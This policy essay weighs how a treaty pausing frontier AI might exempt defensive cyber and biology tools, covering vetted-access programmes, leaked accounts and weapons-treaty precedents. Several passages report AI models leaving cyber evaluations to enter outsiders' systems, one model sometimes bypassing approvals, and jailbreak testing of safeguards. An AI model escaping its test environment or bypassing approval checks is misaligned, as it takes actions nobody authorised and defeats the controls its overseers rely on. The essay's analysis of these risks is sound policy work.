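The field rule in this table exempts medicine and driving. The function rule exempts detection, diagnosis, treatment and patching. The purpose rule exempts anything declared to be for defence against disease or cyberattack.

| System | Field rule | Function rule | Purpose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer classifier | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| AlphaFold | Exempt if medicine includes basic biology | Unclear; predicting a shape is a step towards treatment | Exempt if declared |
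| ESM3 and Evo 2 | Exempt if medicine includes drug discovery, and so is a model that designs toxins | Exempt for listed uses, such as judging whether a mutation causes disease; not for open-ended design | Exempt if declared |
| Automated patching system | Stopped, unless the drafter adds cybersecurity and so admits attack tools | Exempt if it attacks only test copies and returns only repairs | Exempt if declared |
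| Frontier model for vetted defenders | Stopped | Stopped; it does far more than the listed jobs | Exempt |
| gpt-oss-120B | Stopped | Stopped | Exempt if declared, though the developer can't hold downloaders to the declaration |

The function rule gives the most sensible results overall, and it is the only one of the three that exempts the patching system and little else. Like any limit on a product built from a general model, it works best when the developer keeps the model on its own computers. If the patching system needed a new general model, the drafter would also have to exempt that model's training, and the model could be used for attacks.

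Only the purpose rule exempts the frontier model for vetted defenders, but it also exempts almost anything else that a company is willing to call defensive. The company's declaration that the frontier model is for defense is useful only if someone checks who the users are and can cut off their access.

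## Drawing the line by who may use the system

An exemption can depend on who uses the model instead of what kind of model it is. The developer may train a model that could do great harm, but must keep the parameters on its own computers and let only approved defenders use it. Nobody has to show that the model is narrow, passive or better at patching than at attacking, because the rule already treats it as dangerous.

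Restricting who may use a system is a much weaker pause, because the developer still trains the model and may lose control of it. Once the parameters exist, somebody can steal them, and the developer's own staff can use the model to build its successor. Rivals who see one company still advancing also have less reason to stop. Vetting users mostly amounts to a pause on general release, though it can also limit who benefits from a smaller exemption, such as one for retraining an existing model.

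### The case for favouring defenders

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls this approach differential access. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes the aim as promoting AI among cyber defenders while limiting access to capabilities that could threaten national security.

The argument assumes that a hostile state can get a model without the developer's permission, by building its own, stealing one or downloading an open-weight model slightly behind the frontier. If a developer withholds its model from everyone, defenders face such attackers without equivalent tools, which the institute calls an "offensive overhang". The institute complains that developers usually consider how a capability could be misused without asking which defenders could use it safely. A global pause that held would weaken this argument,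 though it would not prevent theft.

The institute's framework for developers has three levels of access.

| Level | Capabilities it suits | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk ones, such as those that open-weight models already have | Everyone, or as many defenders as possible, with help to adopt the tools |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk ones | Users in tiers, with fewer safeguards for those who pass stricter checks |
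| Deny by Default | The most dangerous, such as those that would give a criminal gang the abilities of a nation state | A few selected defenders under continuous monitoring; at the extreme, only the developer and governments |

The access level depends first on the model's skill in cybersecurity. Evaluators score the model in several areas, from 0 for no ability to 6 for the ability of a well-resourced state, and use the highest score. Safeguards that block the dangerous skills can justify wider access.

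Developers then assess each defender's maturity (how securely and competently it could use the model) and its criticality (how much other people depend on it). A company that makes an operating system usually scores high on both, so it might get the model with almost no safeguards. A security researcher might be allowed to prove that a flaw is exploitable but not to plan an attack on a named target. Many water utilities and hospitals are critical but immature, so they badly need protection, but their access would also be easier to steal.

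### One model under two names

Anthropic began a large trial of restricted access in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at exploiting software for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners that could use it, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

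In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on any one of most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Potential harm on that scale is a reasonable basis for choosing the first few hundred users, but an attack on a single hospital would rarely affect nearly as many people.

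A week later, Anthropic released a successor under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5. Requests to it pass through classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. The classifiers sent most requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Project Glasswing's members got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic keeps traffic from both for 30 days to help it detect misuse.

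The next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, followed in September with a finer division. The public version may now look for software flaws, but Anthropic still redirects requests for exploits, penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) and scans of compiled programs. Anthropic therefore restricts the public version by function and grants wider access according to who the user is. The looser public rule particularly helps small defenders, who can search their own code for flaws without applying for access.

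Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access. The scheme began as a list of invited companies and now works more like a licence. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) accepts applications from customers on any paid plan, including individuals. The current model, Mythos 5.2, is open to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

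### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen other customers' cyber requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security work, the newest in August being GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI tested how often each would carry out requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login. Sol completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Removing the filters made little difference because Sol itself had learned to refuse. In one example, GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied a program that gets around a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies, which can let a thief into somebody's accounts. A tester and a thief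 could type the same request, so preventing misuse depends on OpenAI knowing whether it has approved the person asking.

OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors their accounts and requires legal statements about the work they will do. Since September, it has also required individual users to have hardware security keys, small devices that prevent anyone from logging in with only a stolen password.

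OpenAI delayed its next general model, Astra, a few days before announcing GPT-5.6-Cyber, because Astra reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI built the defenders' model by training Sol further, and it fell below the level OpenAI classes as critical. A pause could copy this arrangement by halting new frontier models and letting approved defenders use a specially trained version of an old one. This exemption would be far smaller than one for new frontier training. MIRI's limit on post-training might allow it, depending on how much compute the extra training took, but the congressional bill would forbid it if Sol counts as a covered system.

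### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Restricted access helped defenders find flaws. By early June, Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, and another in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found over 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system that could each give an attacker greater control of a machine.

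Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Open Source For You's *IBM Joins Project Glasswing Amid 10,000+ Flaw Discovery*. It had reported 530 of them to maintainers, who had patched and published 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Across all severities, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects as of 22 May and knew of patches for 97, about 6%, according to a count quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

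Meanwhile, CyberScoop reports that customers using Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the public model Opus 4.8, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The comparison is biased against Mythos Preview, because a company can repair its own code much faster than a volunteer can check a stranger's report, and the 97 patches don't include the partners' repairs to their own software. But it suggests that the supply of people who can make repairs mattered more than access to the best model. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes tiered access, argues that finding and patching flaws is a better strategy than restricting the leading tools. Based on these figures, a pause that kept existing models available and paid for more maintainers might protect more software than an exemption for a new frontier model would.

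### When access leaks

Approved defenders are attractive targets, because a thief who gets into one of their accounts can use the model without its safeguards. The risk grows with the number of approved organisations. Suppose each has a 1% chance a year of losing control of an account, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does. With 200, the chance is about 87%. Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. At the same 1% rate, thieves would get into thousands of accounts a year.

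A leaked account can be contained, because the developer can close it and stored records may show what the thief asked for. Stolen parameters are far worse, because the thief can run the model without anyone watching, so a treaty should require much stronger security from the developer than from its users. Security requirements do little about an approved user who is also an attacker, such as a penetration tester who withholds a few of the flaws found in a client's systems in order to sell them.

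People outside the scheme can also try to get past the public version's safeguards. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

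### Who gets left out

"Hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, so even 200 organisations are at most 0.1% of the total. Authors from IAPS complain in Lawfare that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that most need it. A small water company with one IT technician may pass the vetting and still have nobody who can operate the model.

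A head start for large companies can make things worse for small ones that are slow to install patches, because attackers can learn from each patch where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos wrote an exploit for a publicly disclosed Windows flaw in 31 minutes. Once criminals have similar tools, a hospital that takes a month to install patches could be attacked through every flaw that better-equipped defenders find.

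Subsidies can help a little. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits, among others. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) also describes putting the company's models into products that security firms already sell, so a hospital can benefit without hiring anybody to run a model.

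Anthropic does something similar by selling the model's results without giving users direct access. Since August, Claude Security customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access, and that seems right. An attacker could still upload somebody else's open-source program and get a list of its flaws, so Anthropic needs to check who owns or maintains the code.

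For a drafter, this is probably the most useful idea in the companies' schemes. Only the few firms that operate the model need close vetting, while a hospital needs to prove little more than that the code is its own. It doesn't help with defensive work that needs open-ended conversation with a model, such as investigating an unfamiliar attack.

### When rivals catch up

Restricting users limits access to a capability only until somebody else offers it without restrictions. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Open-weight models, which trail the frontier by several months, would then offer similar skills, and no developer could control who used them.

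That may be too little time for repairs. By 22 May, maintainers were known to have patched 97 of the disclosed flaws. If they made all those patches in the six and a half weeks after Project Glasswing's launch, fixing the other 1,499 at that pace would take nearly two years. They would probably speed up, since many reports were new and an average repair took about two weeks. But Anthropic was finding new flaws much faster than anyone was fixing the old ones.

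Anthropic's public models have also caught up with its restricted ones. In one of the company's tests, Opus 5.5 with safeguards off rediscovered 81.3% of known flaws, against 78.3% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. The public uses Opus 5.5 with safeguards on, so vetting now mostly determines who may have them removed. A treaty that listed restricted models by name would soon be out of date unless it also stopped other models from overtaking them.

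A pause that bound everyone would solve much of this problem, because rivals could not legally catch up. But other developers and countries would ask why only one company may train the defenders' model, and they would want permission to train their own. If they all got it, the frontier would keep advancing under the exemption.

### Trusted users, unreliable systems

Vetting addresses harm that comes from the user, but a model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outsiders' systems during cyber evaluations, though nobody had asked them to leave the test. The people running those evaluations had a protective purpose and were at least as trustworthy as a typical approved defender.

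The incidents are strong evidence against exempting a model just because its users are trustworthy. They are less informative about ordinary defensive work, since evaluators often remove safeguards and tell a model to attack, while a customer scanning its own code does neither. Daybreak Red is an intermediate case. Its users, like evaluators, can order attacks with few safeguards in place, although OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

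OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk "whether from misuse or misalignment". It advises Daybreak users to run them in isolated environments with no open internet, to test those environments regularly and to have software review risky actions before the models take them. This is sensible advice, but OpenAI's own specialists failed to contain their models, and a hospital's security team will have less time and skill. The models may also get around some of these controls. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 still sometimes bypasses approvals.

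An exemption based on users should license the environment in which people use the system as well as the people themselves. An inspector could require an isolated network, a written list of permitted targets and an independent way to switch the system off. The developer could host such an environment for many small defenders, which would be safer than asking each of them to build one.

### Approved biologists

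Access rules for biology are similar. Fable 5.1 answers ordinary medical questions but passes life sciences research requests to other models. Approved scientists can use Mythos 5.1 for that research through a separate programme, and Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government.

Vaccine researchers could lose a useful tool without this access. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source protein-design tools and had outside laboratories test the proteins it designed. Nearly half bound to their targets, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic calls typical. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and binding is only an early step towards a drug. Still, the results suggest that a general model can get more out of narrow tools, which makes it somewhat less likely that narrow AI alone would deliver most of the medical benefit during a pause.

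Vetting may be more practical in biology, because the work needs laboratories and many of them already answer to safety committees. A leak could do far more harm than in cybersecurity, though, so a drafter might admit thousands of security teams but only a few dozen biology laboratories, and exclude the most dangerous virus work.

### The six test systems

This line only works if somebody can refuse access, so it depends heavily on where the parameters are.

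| System | Can somebody restrict it to approved users? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer classifier | Yes, but with almost no gain in safety | Better exempted for everyone |
| AlphaFold | Only a new version whose parameters stay private | Better exempted for everyone |
| ESM3 and Evo 2 | Only private successors; Evo 2's parameters are public | Successors exempt for approved laboratories |
| Automated patching system | Yes, if the company runs it | Exempt for approved users; others can receive repairs for their own code |
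| Frontier model for vetted defenders | Yes, until somebody steals it | Exempt, and frontier training continues |
| gpt-oss-120B | No | New models of this kind stopped, because anyone could download them |

Drawing the line by who may use the system is the most natural way to exempt the frontier model, but no other line weakens the pause more. It is also unnecessary for the cancer classifier and AlphaFold, where checking every user would burden hospitals and biologists for little benefit.

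### Whose defenders?

AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A treaty could hardly leave that decision to them, since a company earns money from each customer it approves. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, propose a federal programme to expand the companies' efforts. An article in War on the Rocks proposes verified, logged and auditable access for qualified defenders at federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors, with a quick way to admit more defenders in an emergency.

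Both proposals concern American defenders, and other governments would reasonably want the same for theirs. Events in June suggest that would be hard to arrange. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the White House ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off every user, including Americans. It later restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations. Mythos 5.1 also went only to American organisations at first, while Anthropic negotiated with the government about partners abroad. The United States is unlikely to approve access for China's defenders if it hesitates to share such a model with those of its allies.

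The two governments would also disagree about who counts as a defender. IAPS lists the US National Security Agency among the defenders that should get priority. The agency protects American networks, but it also spies on foreign ones, so China would be unlikely to accept it as purely defensive. The United States would say the same of a Chinese agency. If each country licensed its own defenders without outside checks, either could approve its military hackers.

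Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body could make an exemption conditional on licensing users. The American and Chinese vetoes would prevent the worst abuses but might also prevent any agreement on a list of users. To confirm that a model does only defensive work, inspectors would want to read users' requests and the model's answers. Those records would include unrepaired flaws in hospitals and power grids, which no government would willingly show to a rival's inspectors.

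One partial solution is to delay disclosure. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it published cryptographic hashes of its findings on many unrepaired flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It reveals almost nothing about the contents but lets anyone check later that they haven't been changed. A treaty could require operators to publish hashes of their records at once and open the records after the flaws are repaired. Inspectors could then check past work without learning how to attack a system that is still vulnerable. However, they might discover a violation months late, and an operator could leave its worst activity out of the records unless inspectors also monitored the chips.

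Governments might find it easier to agree on which software to protect than on whose defenders to trust. American and Chinese companies both use Linux, and a published repair protects users in either country. A jointly supervised centre could run one restricted model on widely used open-source software and send the flaws it found to the maintainers, without giving either government's agencies direct access to the model. Both governments would have to trust the centre's staff not to leak flaws before the maintainers repaired them. Hospitals would still need help with their own private systems, which neither government could let the other's inspectors see.

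## How earlier bans exempted protective work

Governments argued over who counts as a defender long before AI. A laboratory that develops an anthrax vaccine needs some anthrax, and an army that tests gas masks needs some nerve agent. Governments that banned these weapons therefore had to decide what to let people keep if they said they were protecting others. They faced similar decisions over nuclear explosions, research on dangerous viruses and software for breaking into computers.

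### Germs and toxins

The Biological Weapons Convention separates banned work from permitted work almost entirely by purpose. Members promise never to develop, make or keep germs or toxins without a peaceful justification. The first article, reproduced on the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*, allows them for "prophylactic" purposes, meaning disease prevention, and for "protective or other peaceful purposes". The article mentions quantities but gives no figure, and the treaty created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council.

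The convention came into force in March 1975. By then the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and made vaccines and drugs, but also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and no foreign government had the right to inspect the site. The Security Council couldn't help because the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after the director of one institute defected in 1989.

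Better wording wouldn't have stopped this, since no reasonable person thinks "protective" covers making tonnes of anthrax for weapons. But the exemption helped hide the programme, because a country that is allowed to work on vaccines has an innocent explanation for its microbiologists and fermenters.

An American dispute in 2001 did depend on wording. That September, The New York Times disclosed three secret projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, though neither project used dangerous germs. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it. The Bush administration called all three defensive and therefore legal.

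Critics had a good argument that the bomb broke the ban. The permission for protective work covers only germs and toxins, while a second paragraph bans weapons designed to deliver them for hostile use and makes no exception for protection. A supporter of the project could reply that a copy built for testing isn't designed for hostile use. Nobody had the authority to settle the question, and the United States had not listed the projects in the annual declarations that members exchange. That summer it had also rejected a plan to add inspections. The projects may well have been defensive, but the United States probably would not have accepted the same explanation from Iraq.

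### Nerve agents by the gram

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a test worded much like the germ treaty's for the chemicals on Schedule 1, its list of the most dangerous ones, including sarin. Members may have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, in types and quantities "strictly limited to those which can be justified". Unlike the germ treaty, the convention also sets numerical limits, which are in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

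| Where a member makes the chemicals | For what purposes | Limit | Inspectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the country | All four | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in any year | At every site below except small laboratories |
| One "single small-scale facility" | All four | The national tonne; vessels of at most 100 litres each, and 500 litres in total, leaving out the smallest | Yes |
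| One further facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Small laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

The treaty is stricter about protective work than about medicine. A country can make these chemicals for protection at no more than two sites and must declare both, but a university studying one as a possible drug can make up to 100 grams a year without telling the inspectors. The stricter rule is sensible because testing a gas mask requires much of the same knowledge as planning a gas attack. People who want an exemption for defensive AI usually ask for the opposite, that defenders get more freedom than everyone else.

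A member must describe a new facility to the treaty's secretariat at least 180 days before it opens. Every year the member reports how much of each chemical the facility made, used and stored, and forecasts production for the year ahead. Inspectors visit and install instruments. At the sites limited to 10 kilograms, they also check that the quantities fit the declared purpose. The UK government (2016) tells companies that any declared Schedule 1 production facility is subject to inspection. For less dangerous chemicals, inspections begin only above a set quantity.

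A tonne is plenty for testing masks and antidotes but very little for a war. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a tonne is far more than a terrorist needs, since the Aum Shinrikyo cult used a few kilograms of sarin in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. The one-tonne limit therefore mainly restrains armies, and a country has to guard its few sites to keep the chemicals from thieves.

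Members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. The treaty has not prevented every attack. Syria used sarin and chlorine after joining, and Britain accused Russian agents of using Novichok, a nerve agent, in Salisbury in 2018. But no publicly known attack used chemicals from a declared protective facility. Syria hid some of its stock, and chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that a limit on Schedule 1 chemicals could not cover.

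The list was slow to change. The *Declarations Handbook* (2022) from the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate, notes that members first amended the treaty's lists of chemicals in 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, including Novichok agents. Using these agents as weapons had always been illegal, but the one-tonne ceiling and the rules on facilities did not cover them until then.

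### Peaceful nuclear explosions

When governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. Article V promised to share the benefits with other members. The nuclear powers would carry out explosions for them under international observation, without charging for research and development. This exemption was for industry rather than protection, but it raised the same problem because the permitted device worked just like the forbidden one.

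The drafters dealt with this problem by exempting only a service, which the nuclear powers would provide without handing over the device. Members without nuclear weapons may not make or acquire them, or any "other nuclear explosive devices", whatever the purpose.

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1974 it set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, which used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, and it argued that it had kept its promise. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would not accept this argument, and it ended its nuclear cooperation after the test. Raja Ramanna, who led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

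India did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It took advantage of supply agreements that required peaceful use but did not forbid nuclear explosives. The main exporters of nuclear technology then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and began requiring buyers to promise not to make any nuclear explosive, even for peaceful purposes.

The United States and the Soviet Union had to close a similar gap. The 150-kiloton cap in their Threshold Test Ban Treaty did not cover peaceful explosions, so either side could have tested a larger warhead and claimed the explosion was for excavation. A second treaty, signed in 1976, put the same cap on each peaceful explosion.

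No country ever received a peaceful nuclear explosion under Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The engineering uses were expensive and left radioactive contamination, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which is still not in force, would prohibit peaceful explosions too. The exemption provided almost no benefit, but India used the idea behind it to present a weapons test as peaceful.

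### The American pause on virus research

The closest precedent for an AI pause is the American halt to some gain-of-function research, in which scientists change an organism to give it a new property or strengthen an existing one. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air.

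The U.S. government (2014) told researchers that they could continue surveillance of natural flu strains, computer modelling, and work on single genes that produced no live virus. The pause was voluntary for research under existing grants, and private laboratories could carry on. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research by finding in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security".

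The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. It made at least one mistake. KBIA (2014) reported that Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, had been ordered to stop projects that included surveillance of circulating flu, which the rules were supposed to exempt.

Within about two months, NIH had let seven projects resume, five on MERS and two on influenza, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014). The MERS researchers were adapting the virus to infect mice, because they had no small animal in which to study it and the disease was still spreading. In GBH's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014), the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby gave a different reason for letting coronavirus work resume, which was that nobody was trying to make those viruses more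 contagious in humans. His reason was low risk, whereas the official test was urgent need. Both favoured the mouse experiments, but they can conflict, because the AI tool that defenders need most urgently may also be the most dangerous.

The pause stopped 21 projects, and by its end NIH had funded 10 of them through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. TheBlaze (2017), citing the New York Times, reports that five of the 10 were on influenza and five on MERS. The pause lasted 38 months, though officials had planned a 12-month review.

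Some of the hardest decisions were about whether the pause covered a project. In 2016, NIH's infectious-disease institute warned that it might cover a grant to EcoHealth Alliance for work on bat coronaviruses, according to a letter published by Judicial Watch (2022), a conservative legal group. NIH then decided that the pause did not apply, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. NIH allowed the work on condition that the researchers stop and report if a modified virus grew much better than the original. In 2021, NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH had nobody in the laboratory, so it depended on the researchers to report such results.

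The policy that replaced the pause in December 2017 required a federal panel to review risky projects before they were funded. Applicants had to show that no safer method would answer their question equally well. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, objected that only dangerous experiments can answer some questions, so those experiments would pass the test. An AI exemption that depends only on whether defenders have a safer alternative would have the same weakness.

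President Trump's May 2025 order covers many more organisms than the 2014 pause. It suspends federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy is ready and calls for a strategy to limit such research in privately funded laboratories (Lathrop GPM, *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*). The White House's science office had 120 days to write the policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*).

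Agencies may still make exceptions under the 2025 order, but they must report each one to the science office for a second review. The order sets no test like the 2014 one for urgent need, so reviewers have less to apply. Institutions also had little time to classify their own work, since an NIH notice of 18 June gave them until 30 June to review all their projects (Elliott 2025).

### Software for breaking in

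The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013, its 41 members added controls aimed at companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. Exporters would need a licence for tools that create or control "intrusion software", and for the technology used to develop it. Such software evades a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions.

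Security researchers objected that the rules covered their own work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a program that gets past a defence and runs a command. Explaining that program to a software maker abroad, or to a foreign colleague in the same office, could count as exporting technology for intrusion software. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty. The controls discouraged people who found flaws in order to fix them, but not criminals, who had never applied for licences.

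The United States dropped its proposal and went back to the other members. In December 2017 they exempted the exchange of technology for two activities:

- **Vulnerability disclosure** means finding a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them.
- **Cyber incident response** means giving the people responsible for dealing with an attack the information they need.

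These definitions are better than a bare reference to defence because they depend on who receives the information, which an investigator can check afterwards much more easily than a motive. A researcher who sends an exploit to the maker of the faulty program is covered, but one who sells it to a spy agency is not, even if the agency promises to use it for protection.

The members have no inspectors, and each applies the controls through its own licensing office. The United States did not put the revised rules into effect until 2022. The exemptions solved most of the researchers' problem, but spyware companies kept selling to governments that spied on journalists, sometimes with an export licence.

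### Wording, quantity or inspection?

| Ban | What it exempts | Limit on quantity | Who checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Protective and other peaceful work | None stated | Nobody | The Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme; the status of some US projects is still open to argument |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection | 1 tonne per country, with lower limits for most sites | International inspectors | Known attacks used undeclared or industrial chemicals |
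| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article V | Explosions carried out by nuclear powers for others | None | International observers, though no country used the service | India, outside the treaty, called a bomb test peaceful |
| Pause on gain-of-function funding | Urgent research, approved case by case | None | The funding agency, mostly on paper | NIH released 10 of 21 projects; a dispute over one grant lasted years |
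| Wassenaar controls | Disclosure of flaws and response to attacks | None | National licensing offices | Researchers could work again; the spyware trade continued |

The chemical exemption has held best. Its wording cannot be the main reason, because the biological treaty also requires types and quantities to be justified. But the chemical treaty sets a numerical limit and provides for inspections to check compliance. The limit would mean little without inspectors. It lets an inspector who finds three tonnes of sarin identify a violation without establishing what the sarin is for, which avoids the kind of argument about intentions that the Americans and their critics had in 2001.

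Other factors may have helped the chemical treaty succeed. It came into force after the Cold War, when many armies had lost interest in gas, and modern troops can protect themselves against gas fairly well. The treaty would also appear to be working if a breach stayed secret. The comparison therefore supports limits with inspection, but two treaties are too few to prove much.

Wording mattered in the nuclear and software cases. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade every nuclear explosive, so its members could not use India's excuse. The Wassenaar members fixed an overbroad control by rewriting it. In both cases, the useful wording referred to something an outsider could observe, either the device or the recipient.

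The funding pause depended on case-by-case approval more than on any of the three. Such approval was manageable with 21 projects and one main funder that could withhold the money. Hundreds of thousands of defenders may want AI tools, and many don't depend on government grants.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A ceiling on chemicals works because people use them up and attackers need more for a bigger attack. Someone who steals one gram from a one-tonne store gets only a millionth of it. AI models are different because a thief who copies the parameters gets the whole model, leaves the owner's copy in place, and can quickly make a thousand more. Limiting a defender to one copy would therefore provide almost no protection.

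Germs are closer to AI in this respect. A small sample can grow into a large one, so limiting the amount of germs is much less useful than limiting the amount of nerve agent. But a laboratory needs time and equipment to grow germs, and destroying the samples can at least remove a stock, whereas nobody can confirm that every copy of a published model is gone.

An inspector can also have a chemist identify a sample from a flask. A model's capabilities are harder to identify, because tests may miss an ability, such as writing exploits, that a user later brings out.

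A government can still count chips, training compute and sites. Limits on these would resemble the chemical treaty's limits on reaction vessels, rather than its one-tonne limit on nerve agent. They can restrict the making of new models, but the counts are a poor measure of what existing models can do, and many of those can run on a small cluster.

The chemical treaty's timetable is also too slow for AI. It requires 180 days' notice for a new chemical facility, but Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after about three months. A new defensive model subject to the same notice period could be two generations old before anyone used it. The delay would harm defenders less under a global pause.

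### What the AI drafts take from these treaties

Scher and colleagues model their preamble on that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises all members the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. They also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for making countries declare facilities. They note that its members declared 97 chemical weapons production sites and have verifiably destroyed most of them. That record is encouraging for a plan to gather AI chips into known data centres, though data centres have many more uses than chemical weapons plants.

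Both of MIRI's drafts also borrow the chemical treaty's challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at another country's request. Under that treaty, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. The treaty in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies instead requires a majority of the council to approve each inspection. The inspected country then has 24 hours to open the site, and inspectors may make at most 20 such visits a year to any one country. Scher and colleagues' version could be even harder to use. Their council approves challenge inspections and acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own site, although each would also gather intelligence on the other.

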